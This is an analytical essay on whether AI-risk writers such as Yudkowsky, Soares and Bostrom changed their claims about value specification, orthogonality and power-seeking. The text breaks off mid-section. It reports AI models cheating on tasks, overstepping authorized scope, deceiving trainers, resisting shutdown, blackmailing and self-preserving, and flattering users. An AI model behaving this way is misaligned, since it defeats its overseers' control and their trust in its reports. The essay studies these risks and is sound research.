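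Soares pointed to the abstract of his own paper, which says that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He thinks the hard part of value specification is picking out concepts that stay good when something very powerful optimizes for them. In his view, an AI doesn't show that it has solved this problem by knowing whom to ring when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He put this problem at less than a fifth of the whole alignment problem. He said he had usually started with the fragility of values because most audiences need that step first, and then moved on to the later steps.

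Bensinger says the flooding cauldron was a toy problem. He and his colleagues wanted to show that nobody could write down a simple mathematical description of an agent that fills a bucket and then stops. They hoped this would annoy someone enough to work out the equations. He says they never thought to ask when a real program would manage to fill a bucket. He also points to qualifications in the talk, such as "sufficiently good at modeling their environment", that limit its claims to very capable systems.

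One commenter still objected. He remembered people at MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do a simple everyday task without its wanting to take over the world, and he considered GPT-4 roughly a general AI. His complaint has some force, because Soares did call the broom realistic. But Soares was talking about a system that tries to maximize a score and is clever enough to see what would lower it, and nobody has established that GPT-4 works like that. The cautious score for the cauldron example is therefore "not yet tested". To call it a miss, a critic would have to show either that GPT-4 meets Soares's condition or that he dropped the condition elsewhere.

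### What each side means by human values

Another commenter suspected that Barnett and most readers took "human values" to mean what people say they value when asked, while MIRI's writers meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for much longer. Yudkowsky calls the latter coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can report ordinary moral opinion fairly well, but that doesn't mean it could make centuries of moral progress.

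Some evidence for this reading dates from 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases an AI might create, and would need full-scale moral argument to decide them. If so, no set of human-labelled examples could fully convey what "good" means, because the labellers don't know yet.

Barnett had anticipated the objection. He treats extrapolated volition as MIRI's hope for an ideal world, not as the minimum needed to keep people alive. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is not asking for perfect alignment, and that current techniques can't even get an AI not to kill literally everyone. Arbital's page on AIs built for one limited task suggests that describing "cure cancer" without terrible side effects might be simpler than describing all of morality, "while still difficult". So MIRI's writers also thought the modest goal was hard, and a defender can't answer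 Barnett just by pointing to the ambitious one.

Bensinger doesn't rely on the ambitious version either. When another commenter argued that a standard well above human moral judgement was reasonable and fitted MIRI's essays, he replied that he didn't think this was the crux. He said his reasons for thinking alignment is hard don't require people or the AI to solve any new problems in moral philosophy. He would be content with an AI that helped build the technology for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down. He thinks making an AI that accepts correction would take far fewer bits than making one that behaves like a trustworthy person, and that extrapolated volition would take far more than either.

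Of the three standards, Soares's is the most useful for this dispute. A judge can be as good as an ordinary person on ordinary questions and still be a bad target for a powerful optimizer. Suppose a model wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. Its mistakes will rarely matter if people bring it a few plans of their own. But if a system searches through a million bad plans for one that gets approval, about a thousand will pass, and the system may well choose one of those. A closely related difficulty, called edge instantiation in the early LessWrong literature, is that the highest-scoring way to satisfy a goal tends to be an extreme case its author never considered. Barnett lists it among the difficulties that MIRI foresaw, but GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions don't show that anybody has overcome it.

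Barnett asked Soares to name a moral task that people can do but models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares eventually said he doubted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would come up with extrapolated volition, or any similar indirect scheme, when asked what a superintelligent machine should do. But he said this tested the ability in question only tangentially, so neither a success nor a failure would resolve much.

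### When understanding arrived

Barnett guesses that the classic authors thought specification was so hard because they expected machines to understand ordinary language only just before reaching general intelligence. That would be too late to use that understanding to make the machines safe.

Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI getting as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general, and that this changes some of their models of AI. He denies that it changes the case for alignment being hard. He argues that if MIRI had thought weak language skills were a big part of the problem, somebody there would have said so in 20 years of writing, and critics should be able to find the sentence.

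Critics have found one text that comes close to saying that language was what made alignment difficult. In 2010 somebody on LessWrong wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." But the writer was making a point about speed. Computers had gone from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters in a few decades, and the writer doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the world would take that long. The exchange suggests that Yudkowsky expected little time between the two, but it doesn't show that he thought language was the source of the difficulty.

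A reader replying to Yudkowsky explained why it still matters whether AI understands human values before it becomes dangerous. On the old view, an AI had to understand human values before it could care about them, but any AI able to understand them would be powerful enough to kill everyone if it didn't care, so developers would have had no safe time to work. Language models understood a good deal about human values while they were still too weak to be lethal, so developers can now use that understanding as a target in training. The reader did not think this removed the danger, because a model might learn to hit the target by deceiving its trainers. He wanted Yudkowsky to acknowledge that the situation had changed rather than just repeat that a superintelligence would of course understand.

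This is a better criticism than the one about genies. Someone can make it while accepting what Yudkowsky says he believed in 2007, and it concerns something that would have given him reason to plan differently if he had known it.

### The note of May 2024 and the argument over memory

In his note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he or MIRI ever thought it would be very hard to get a superintelligence to understand human values. Barnett could not tell whether the note was aimed at him, but he had never claimed they thought this, and he replied that he had said so several times in his post.

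Readers also objected to the statement that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". This is literally true, since the Outcome Pump is a time machine with no mind, but Yudkowsky evidently meant the story to teach readers something about AI. He opens the essay by sorting genies into kinds, including those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and puts the Outcome Pump in the class for which no wish is safe. In *Lost Purposes*, another 2007 essay, he linked to the story while describing people who make wishes "to the genie of an imagined AI".

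Yudkowsky replied that the essay certainly bears on AI, but that he used the mindless device to discuss the task itself, not any particular machine that might perform it. His explanation is sensible, and the reader who raised the objection agreed that nobody should conclude from the parable that AI will be stupid. The note is right about what the essay doesn't show, but it makes the essay sound less relevant to AI than it is.

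The argument then turned to whose account of an old text should count. A reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* imagined that Alice read Yudkowsky's essays in 2008 and Bob read them in 2024. He argued that Bob would know better what they say, because Alice's memory has had 16 years to drift, and that the same applies to Yudkowsky himself. The reviewer complained that people kept denying old readings "not with evidence, not with a better reading", and that the denials made the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer who attracted bad readers. He acknowledged that his comment was mostly feelings.

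His rule works well for deciding what an essay says, but less well for deciding what its author believed, because an essay may leave out something the author took for granted. The best evidence for that is other writing from the same period. Bensinger cites a 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky reused the burning-building example and said explicitly that the challenge was to get the right content into a utility function. That paper is stronger evidence than the 2024 note, because Yudkowsky wrote it long before GPT-4 could be cited against him.

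Another reviewer writes that in 2007 "we" thought it would be impossible to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form. A superintelligence could have done it, but it would have killed us first. By 2023, the reviewer says, language models had done it without killing anyone. The reviewer thinks many people had changed their minds by the time of GPT-3, and that people in middle age easily forget doing so. This is believable as an account of what one reader thought, but it is unclear how many other people "we" includes.

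A year later, Barnett said he had been too careless with his language and people had predictably misread him, but he stood by the content. He also thought he had been wrong to reply within MIRI's framing of the problem, and he restated one of his main ideas without it. He said people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would pursue rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models instead usually do what their users mean.

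### Do models still do what users mean?

Barnett's restatement is about conduct, so the behaviour of later models can be evidence against it. Two reports from 2026 provide such evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tasks. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

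Neither report refutes the word "usually", because a model could cheat on some tasks and still do what was wanted on nearly all of them. Scoring the claim properly would require counting how often models do each. But "usually" is less reassuring for a system that works alone all day than for one that answers questions. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping on each task and performs a thousand independent tasks a day, it has about a 63% chance of overstepping at least once that day (1 − 0.999^1000).

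It is harder to tell whether such a model misunderstands its users or doesn't care what they want. One test is to describe the conduct to the same model in a separate conversation and ask whether the user would approve. If it answers no, it had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. Concealment would also be evidence of this, since a model has no reason to hide something it believes is welcome. From the general descriptions alone, not caring seems more likely. Models this capable can normally recognize cheating when someone describes it to them, and tests of authorized scope make little sense unless someone has set limits for the model to observe. A third possibility is that the model loses track of a limit during a long task.

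"Not caring" here means only that the user's intention did not decide the model's behaviour on that occasion. It does not show that the model has a secret goal of its own. A model can learn to cheat simply because training rewarded it for passing checks that cheating could also pass. In that case, the reward ranked outcomes differently from how the developers would, which is a classic specification failure. Even a model that can tell good conduct from bad when asked can learn to cheat this way if its training rewards something cruder than good conduct.

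These reports don't bear on Barnett's claim that models can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, but his claim that models carry out what users intend looks weaker than it did in 2023, at least for the most capable models working on their own. In his apparent reply to Yudkowsky, he asked whether it would contradict the theory to observe a model that does long computer tasks about as well as a top-percentile person, follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down. GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters described it, could not be such a model.

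### Verdicts

| Claim | Author | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An advanced AI will not understand human values | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger | Misreading |
| Value specification is hard | Bensinger | Clarification |
| Value specification is hard | Soares | Simplification |
| Value specification is hard | Yudkowsky | Cannot be told |
| Making an AI care is hard | All three | No change of claim to judge |
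| Machines will master language only at a late stage | Bensinger | Open revision |

The charge about understanding fails the second part of the five-part test, because nobody has found the three authors asserting the claim about a superintelligence or relying on it. Some of their readers did not take them to be making this claim. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader explains that Yudkowsky's AI would put everybody on a dopamine drip to make them happy, and would listen to their protests and fully understand them as it did so.

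The specification claim passes the first part, because someone can believe it is hard to make an AI care about the right things without believing it is hard to specify what those things are. It partly passes the second. The 2017 talk and the Arbital page on complexity both treat specifying values as hard and important, but neither says whether a judge as good as an ordinary person would count as a solution. If it would, GPT-4 is strong contrary evidence and the third part is satisfied, but if the solution has to survive powerful optimization, the relevant evidence is not yet available.

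Bensinger says that MIRI settled on the term "value specification" in 2014 for a "smallish but nontrivial part" of the problem, and that its use of the term has been needlessly confusing. This account fits the older texts fairly well, which is all his conclusions require. Soares says he started with fragile values because beginners need that step first, and he supplied the rest when challenged. But a listener in 2017 would hardly have guessed that choosing the right values was less than a fifth of the problem.

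Yudkowsky's case is the closest to a retreat. He satisfies the fourth part of the test, since he presents the caring claim as the point of the larger argument all along. He also kept his conclusion, but it may not depend on the specification claim. Suppose success requires both specifying values and making an AI care about them, and that somebody in 2016 gave the first a 50% chance and the second an independent 10% chance. The chance of success was then 5%. Completely solving specification would raise it only to 10%, and that person could honestly remain very alarmed.

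The same calculation supports Barnett's modest conclusion, because the chance of success has doubled. Anyone who says GPT-4 is no good news at all has to explain why, for instance by saying they always put the chance of solving specification near 100%. Yudkowsky has said that even a perfect black box for rating outcomes would leave alignment too hard, but that doesn't show how hard he thought the box would be to build. His texts from before 2023 don't distinguish an ordinary judge of outcomes from one that would stay reliable under optimization, so we can't tell from them whether he changed his view or only restated it.

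The caring claim has not changed, and all three authors still hold it. It has not yet been tested for superintelligence. The 2026 reports give it some support in weaker systems, although a critic could reply that developers may fix such faults in the next model.

Bensinger admits that AI developed language skills earlier than he expected. But he says little about what developers could do with an AI that understands people before it becomes dangerous, and his critics would like him to say more.

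The leading authors predicted that a powerful optimizer would take its *objective* literally, whatever it understood about the people who wrote it, but they did not predict that a superintelligence would fail to understand plain English. Barnett's claim about what LessWrong's users commonly believed around 2015 is too broad for these texts to establish. Checking it would require a sample of old threads.

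## Second case: did "possible" become "probable"?

Critics also say that defenders of the classic writing prove that a hostile superintelligence could exist, then use the proof as though it showed that one is likely. Geraschenko made an early version of this complaint on Arbital in 2016, and Sasha Cooper worked it out more fully in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Three claims under one name

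Cooper found people using "the orthogonality thesis" for three different claims:

- the cautious claim, that almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly;
- the middle claim, that there is a substantial chance of hostile AI, so caution is wise;
- the bold claim, that intelligence and motives have almost no relation, so alignment is extremely unlikely.

Cooper thinks the middle claim may well be true. The objection is that this claim is about the real world and needs its own evidence, and an argument about which minds are possible provides almost none.

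The name makes the confusion worse, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make the thesis the bold claim. Cooper ran two small polls on how readers understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people said it implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is theoretically possible, though someone had already commented there that the bold reading was clearly false. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it in the bold sense, a range so wide that it shows little more than that both readings were common.

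Cooper also found the bold reading, or something close to it, in print. David Denkenberger and colleagues cited Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario associated with *Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect, without a specific reason, to hit a tiny target in an enormous space. None of them wrote the papers that introduced the thesis, so those papers need checking separately.

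### What the original texts claim

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom makes the cautious claim, stating the thesis with "could in principle". One of his three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do is to find out who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. If the designers are competent, he says, we can expect the AI to pursue the goal they chose. This method would be useless to someone who thought an AI's goal was a random draw.

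He comes nearer to the middle claim in his conclusion, where he says it is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This bears on likelihood, although he offers little support for it in the paper. It also falls short of a forecast, because people may choose to build something harder if it suits their purpose better. Cooper points out that the remark contradicts the bold claim, since it implies that some goals are more likely than others to end up in an AI.

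Armstrong defends the thesis that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with almost any goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Cooper objects to his further statement that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have. Cooper thinks this more naturally means that every goal is about equally likely. A hurried reader might read it that way too, but the word "could" better fits the cautious claim that such agents are possible.

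Arbital's weak and strong forms of the thesis are both about what someone could design. The strong form says that a mind that wants only paperclips need not be twisted or inefficient, which people could easily mistake for Cooper's bold claim. But a printer can print a page of random dots as easily as a page of text, and this doesn't mean that most printed pages are random dots. The Arbital page says directly that the thesis leaves open whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximizer or a nice AI.

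Even the strong form is open to doubt. In the comments, Christiano thought 99% confidence in it was far too high, if it means that an agent with any given goal can be as efficient as any other agent. His reason is not comforting, because he thought that if some goals are unsuitable for a powerful mind, human values are more likely to be among them than paperclips.

### A thousand goals

Suppose a superintelligence could have any of 1,000 goals, and only ten of them are safe. If somebody draws one at random, with every goal equally likely, the chance of a dangerous goal is 99%. The possibility claim is only that a superintelligence could have each of these goals. It doesn't depend on a random draw, and it would still be true if developers aimed for the ten safe goals and nearly always succeeded.

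Now suppose that training makes each safe goal *k* times as likely as each dangerous one. The risk is then

990 / (990 + 10*k*).

Training would have to favour safe goals by a factor of 99 to reduce the risk to 50%, and by a factor of 9,801 to reduce it to 1%. If training favoured dangerous goals, *k* would be below 1 and the risk would be higher than 99%. Orthogonality is compatible with all of these values of *k*, so the dispute about likelihood is entirely about which value is right.

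The 99% also depends on how we count the goals. If we split each safe goal into 100 slightly different versions, there are 1,000 safe goals and 990 dangerous ones, so a random draw is dangerous just under 50% of the time, even though the AI hasn't changed.

Training a neural network is very different from drawing a function at random. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, illustrates this with an example from an essay he had read in draft, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function drawn at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right, but the network learned to add pairs it wasn't trained on.

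Turner criticised an argument that training will probably produce "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument's premise was that more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. Evan Hubinger, a defender of such arguments, agreed that nobody can validly count functions in this way. He said his own arguments relied on counting the parameter settings of a network that would produce each behaviour. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to do the counting.

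The addition example shows that counting is a poor guide to what training produces, but not that training favours safe goals. Networks also systematically learn the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys in their own right, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

### What the thesis was for

Defenders reply that the thesis was meant only to answer people who believed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and therefore do it. That belief is about every possible superintelligence, so a single possible exception is enough to refute it, whether or not the exception is likely.

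On this account, the case for "probable" rests on other premises. People's values are detailed, and small errors in copying them could be disastrous. Developers influence an AI's goals only indirectly, through training. An AI that had learned to deceive its trainers would look like a success, and companies have strong reasons to release a system that looks like one. These premises don't assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random, because developers who aim carefully at a small target can still miss. The defenders also argue, fairly, that the burden of proof falls on the developers. An engineer who wants to open a bridge has to give a reason to think it will stand, and can't just point out that nobody has proved it will probably collapse.

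The texts support much of this reply. The Arbital page gives two reasons for discussing orthogonality: it is possible to build a nice AI, and it is possible to fail, in which case the AI will not decide on its own to be nice. Geraschenko compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. Yudkowsky conceded in reply that the sheer number of possible minds "doesn't finish the story". This was in 2016, well before anyone could cite a language model as evidence against him. He said the point was useful against people who start by asking what AIs will want, as though all AIs would want the same thing.

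One commenter on Cooper's post quoted a four-step argument that Yudkowsky had sent to the economist Bryan Caplan. It goes from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability to the conclusion that AI is not automatically nice and "by default does things we regard as harmful". The commenter objected that these steps leave open whether AI would be easy to align. They added, borrowing an example from Garfinkel, that cars could in principle have any goals too. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence, which the first commenter had not seen, begins "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve".

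The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report is an even clearer case of keeping the premises apart. He argued in six steps: that powerful, goal-directed AI will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build it, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, that some misaligned systems will seek power, that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and that such an outcome would be a catastrophe. He estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

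65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave the step about the difficulty of alignment only 40%, so he can hardly have thought that orthogonality had settled it.

This reply applies to authors who supply the extra premises, but not to someone who, when asked why disaster is likely, answers that intelligence and goals are separate axes on a graph. Cooper says several conversations of this kind prompted the post. Another critic, commenting on the forum post *orthogonality is expensive*, calls the official thesis trivially true but says that in practice people use it to argue that a crude AI with a silly goal will keep that goal as it becomes superintelligent. That is a prediction about how minds develop, and it needs its own support.

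Cooper goes too far in saying that the cautious claim has almost no practical relevance. It matters to anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence and trust it to become good, and people still make arguments that would support doing so.

### Critics who make the same slip

Some critics treat evidence about likelihood as though it refuted a claim about possibility. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that tests AI models on dilemmas drawn from science fiction, quotes Bostrom's "could be combined" wording and reports that its data appear to challenge the thesis. It reasons that general intelligence seems to bring common sense with it, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. That may be good evidence against the bold claim about likelihood, but it cannot refute the cautious claim about possibility, because a badly behaved model is still possible even if some models behave well.

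*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that the two evolved together in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Bostrom would agree about living things, since he expected even an alien to care about food, injury and offspring because it too would have evolved. But he wrote that an artificial mind need not care about any of them. The evolutionary argument would be stronger if it showed that training an AI on human writing gives it human motives in a similar way.

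In a LessWrong debate, a critic attacked two different claims in the same essay. The critic opens by denying that a self-improving AI "should be expected" to keep a simple goal from its training, but a note above the essay gives the target as the view that an AI *can* do so. A reader asked which claim the critic meant. A defender in the same thread said that competition between minds would of course favour some goals over others, and that orthogonality had never implied otherwise.

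### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They say the case for existential risk depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will outgrow human control requires general intelligence, the wide-ranging ability people have, including the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow, and if it keeps one meaning, they argue, at least one premise is false.

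This is a charge of equivocation, so it could succeed even if nobody retreated. It works against an author who leaves "intelligence" undefined, but Bostrom defined it in 2012 as something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He added that the thesis could hold even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because an excellent planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The Arbital page says more bluntly that if an AI can build structures around stars, it doesn't matter whether a philosopher would call it intelligent.

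So the disagreement is about whether planning skill alone is enough to overpower humanity. Müller and Cannon would have to show that any mind that can plan at that level can also question its goals, and that questioning them would lead it to better ones. The second claim may be harder to show. In a forum discussion of their argument, one reader suggested that an AI that reasons about morality only as well as people do would be rather frightening, given how often people reach the wrong conclusions.

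### How much power an AI would seek

Instrumental convergence raises the same problem of strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals;
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek those things;
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to seek enough of them to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed.

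Thorstad uses money to illustrate the difference. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world.

Bostrom asserts both Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit in a single sentence, when he says that certain things would help with many goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the sentence before, he wrote "almost any intelligent agent", so the strength of his claim varies even within a paragraph. But he states the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit openly, so anyone can dispute it. Many later writers define the thesis as Goal Realization alone. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini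 (2024), defines it this way, but also says that dangerous power-seeking is likely only "under certain assumptions". That wording keeps the claim that power is useful separate from the prediction that AIs will seek it.

Bostrom also gives an argument for the catastrophic step that applies to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it can build self-copying space probes, it needs almost no extra resources to reach each further star system. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter for computers and defences, so it would have reason to keep expanding. He says this may not hold for an agent that lacks such technology or faces rivals of similar strength. The argument therefore works best if one AI pulls far ahead of the others, a point the classic writers disagreed about in their debate over takeoff.

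Thorstad and Bostrom are mostly describing different agents. Bostrom's agent wants only digits of pi, so it has no other values to weigh against expansion, while Thorstad's has many values, as people do. Here too, the kind of agent developers are likely to build depends on training.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. Its power in a state *s* is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

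Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V*(*s*) is the value of the best plan starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

They then shuffle the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can settle in one of three states, "off", A or B, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to them in any order. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. The theorems generalize this result. A choice that keeps more futures open is optimal for at least as many shufflings as one that keeps fewer open, and being off leaves only one future. Turner and colleagues conjectured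 that optimal agents who care about the distant future would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. An agent with power in this technical sense is only well placed to get what it wants, which might be to save the whales.

He also replaces the single "off" state with a "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 98 states, and the only others are A and B. One of Dreamland's states then gets the highest reward in 98% of shufflings, so by the same reasoning most agents would enter Dreamland. If that reasoning holds, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. Someone could reply that a clever agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but that means giving up counting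 states as a way to predict behaviour.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that does not make him more likely to become a criminal.

The objections work well against the step from the theorems to a forecast, but Thorstad is less careful about his own forecast. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect moral training would still reliably conclude that it should switch itself off rather than disempower humanity. As evidence that models handle moral limits well, he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it works alone, as the break-in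 at Hugging Face suggests. Thorstad infers how a system will behave from what it can understand, which is the inference the classic writers warned against.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how strong the tendency is. He finds that a rational agent, even one with random desires, is biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. He does not find a similar bias towards gathering resources, and concludes that such biases give at best weak support to a forecast of catastrophe. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

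Two recent papers partly answer Gallow, though both make concessions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, says that nobody had yet found a satisfactory general way to formalize the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney attempts to formalize it and finds that the claim has some truth but limited predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total control. That exception fits quite well with Bostrom's focus on an AI without rivals. Tarsney also says that the argument for catastrophe needs further premises, including orthogonality.

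*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility that people will override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is. Its argument therefore doesn't need to specify how likely each goal is, which was one of Gallow's complaints. But the paper concedes to him that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, knowing that hungry shoppers have some reason to steal a sandwich doesn't tell us how many will.

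### Turner's change of mind

Turner has become a sharp critic of how people used his theorems. The 2021 paper included a warning that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power, though one LessWrong reader thought the title could still give that impression. In 2024 Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", because he had written two papers of them, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems.

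He blames a mistaken picture of training. The 2021 paper describes agents that choose whatever earns the most reward. In practice, he says, developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and this does not show that the trained network will want reward or plan to get it. He is less critical of his 2022 follow-up, which drops the assumption that agents choose perfectly. He still thinks it is informative about the incentives of systems that actually make decisions to bring about some outcome.

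In a 2026 interview on Doom Debates, Turner said that in late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at about 80% to 85% if people built human-level general AI. He now thinks technical alignment has gone very well, and his remaining worries are mostly about people misusing AI. He also said that Yudkowsky had been wrong on some points about alignment and had not acknowledged it. If Turner is right, that would satisfy part of the test for a retreat, but each point needs its own record of what Yudkowsky claimed and later said.

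### Verdicts by author

| Claim | Author | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated | Bostrom (2012) | Misreading |
| Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated | Armstrong | Misreading |
| Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated | Yudkowsky | Clarification |
| Without a special reason, expect an AI's goal to miss a tiny target | Miles | Cannot be told |
| A superintelligence without rivals would seek unlimited resources | Bostrom (2012) | No change of claim to judge |
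| Results about most reward functions tell us what trained AI will do | Turner | Open revision |
| Orthogonality shows that hostile AI is likely | The people Cooper talked to | Cannot be told |

The charge against Bostrom and Armstrong fails the second part of the test. Neither asserts the bold claim about orthogonality in these papers, and their conclusions don't need it. The ambiguous sentence in Armstrong's paper could mislead a reader, but it is not enough to support the charge.

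Yudkowsky says that AI is harmful "by default", which is a stronger claim than orthogonality can support. But he gives further reasons in the same place, and when Geraschenko pressed him in 2016, he admitted the limits of the argument from the number of possible minds. Even if his arguments about fragile values and deceptive training all failed, that would not show that he had swapped one claim for another.

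Miles comes closest to relying on a random draw, in a single comment. Judging that comment fairly would require seeing how he answered the obvious objection that developers are trying to build safe AI, which is a specific reason to expect better than chance. Turner's case is easier to judge because he says what he used to believe and how much it worried him, and he lowered his estimate of the risk when he dropped the belief.

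The people in Cooper's conversations may have done what critics accuse the whole field of doing. On Cooper's account, they answered doubts about the level of risk with an argument that supports only the cautious claim. Shackel called this the crudest fallacy that a motte-and-bailey doctrine allows. It would become a shared retreat if the same people said they held the bold claim, fell back on Bostrom's paper when challenged, and then went on using the bold claim. Cooper names none of them and gives no dates, so nobody can check whether they did this.

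## Third case: the public argument since 2025, on both sides

In the newest dispute, the bold claim is the title of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes them as writing, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Critics have since brought several charges of evasion against them and their allies. Defenders have their own complaint about one of the best-known critics, the psychologist Steven Pinker.

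### What the book claims, and on what conditions

The title leaves out the condition that the builders use anything like current techniques. The main technique is gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who had children and, unpredictably, left them fond of ice cream. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be just as hard to foresee, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They think the AI would kill us as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

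Yudkowsky and Soares also call the gap between the time before AI can overpower people and the time after the central difficulty of the problem. Before then, engineers can test their ideas and correct an AI that goes wrong. Afterward, whatever they have built has to work on the first try, because an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

These claims are about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, not whether somebody will. Chilson drops the "if" when he writes that Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers will inevitably build one. But *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, lists among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

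Their wording is also a little milder than the book's. They call extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and say such a system is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. An expected outcome might be only slightly more likely than not, while "everyone dies" is unhedged. But MIRI first posted this introduction in February 2025, seven months before the book, so the milder wording can't be a retreat from the book.

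The book's online supplement adds evidence from existing models, in six groups:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (self-copying malicious programs) and left messages for itself;
- several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented;
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks;
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler";
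- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update;
- chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what we would see if it were easy to make AIs nice.

### The charge that no evidence could count against it

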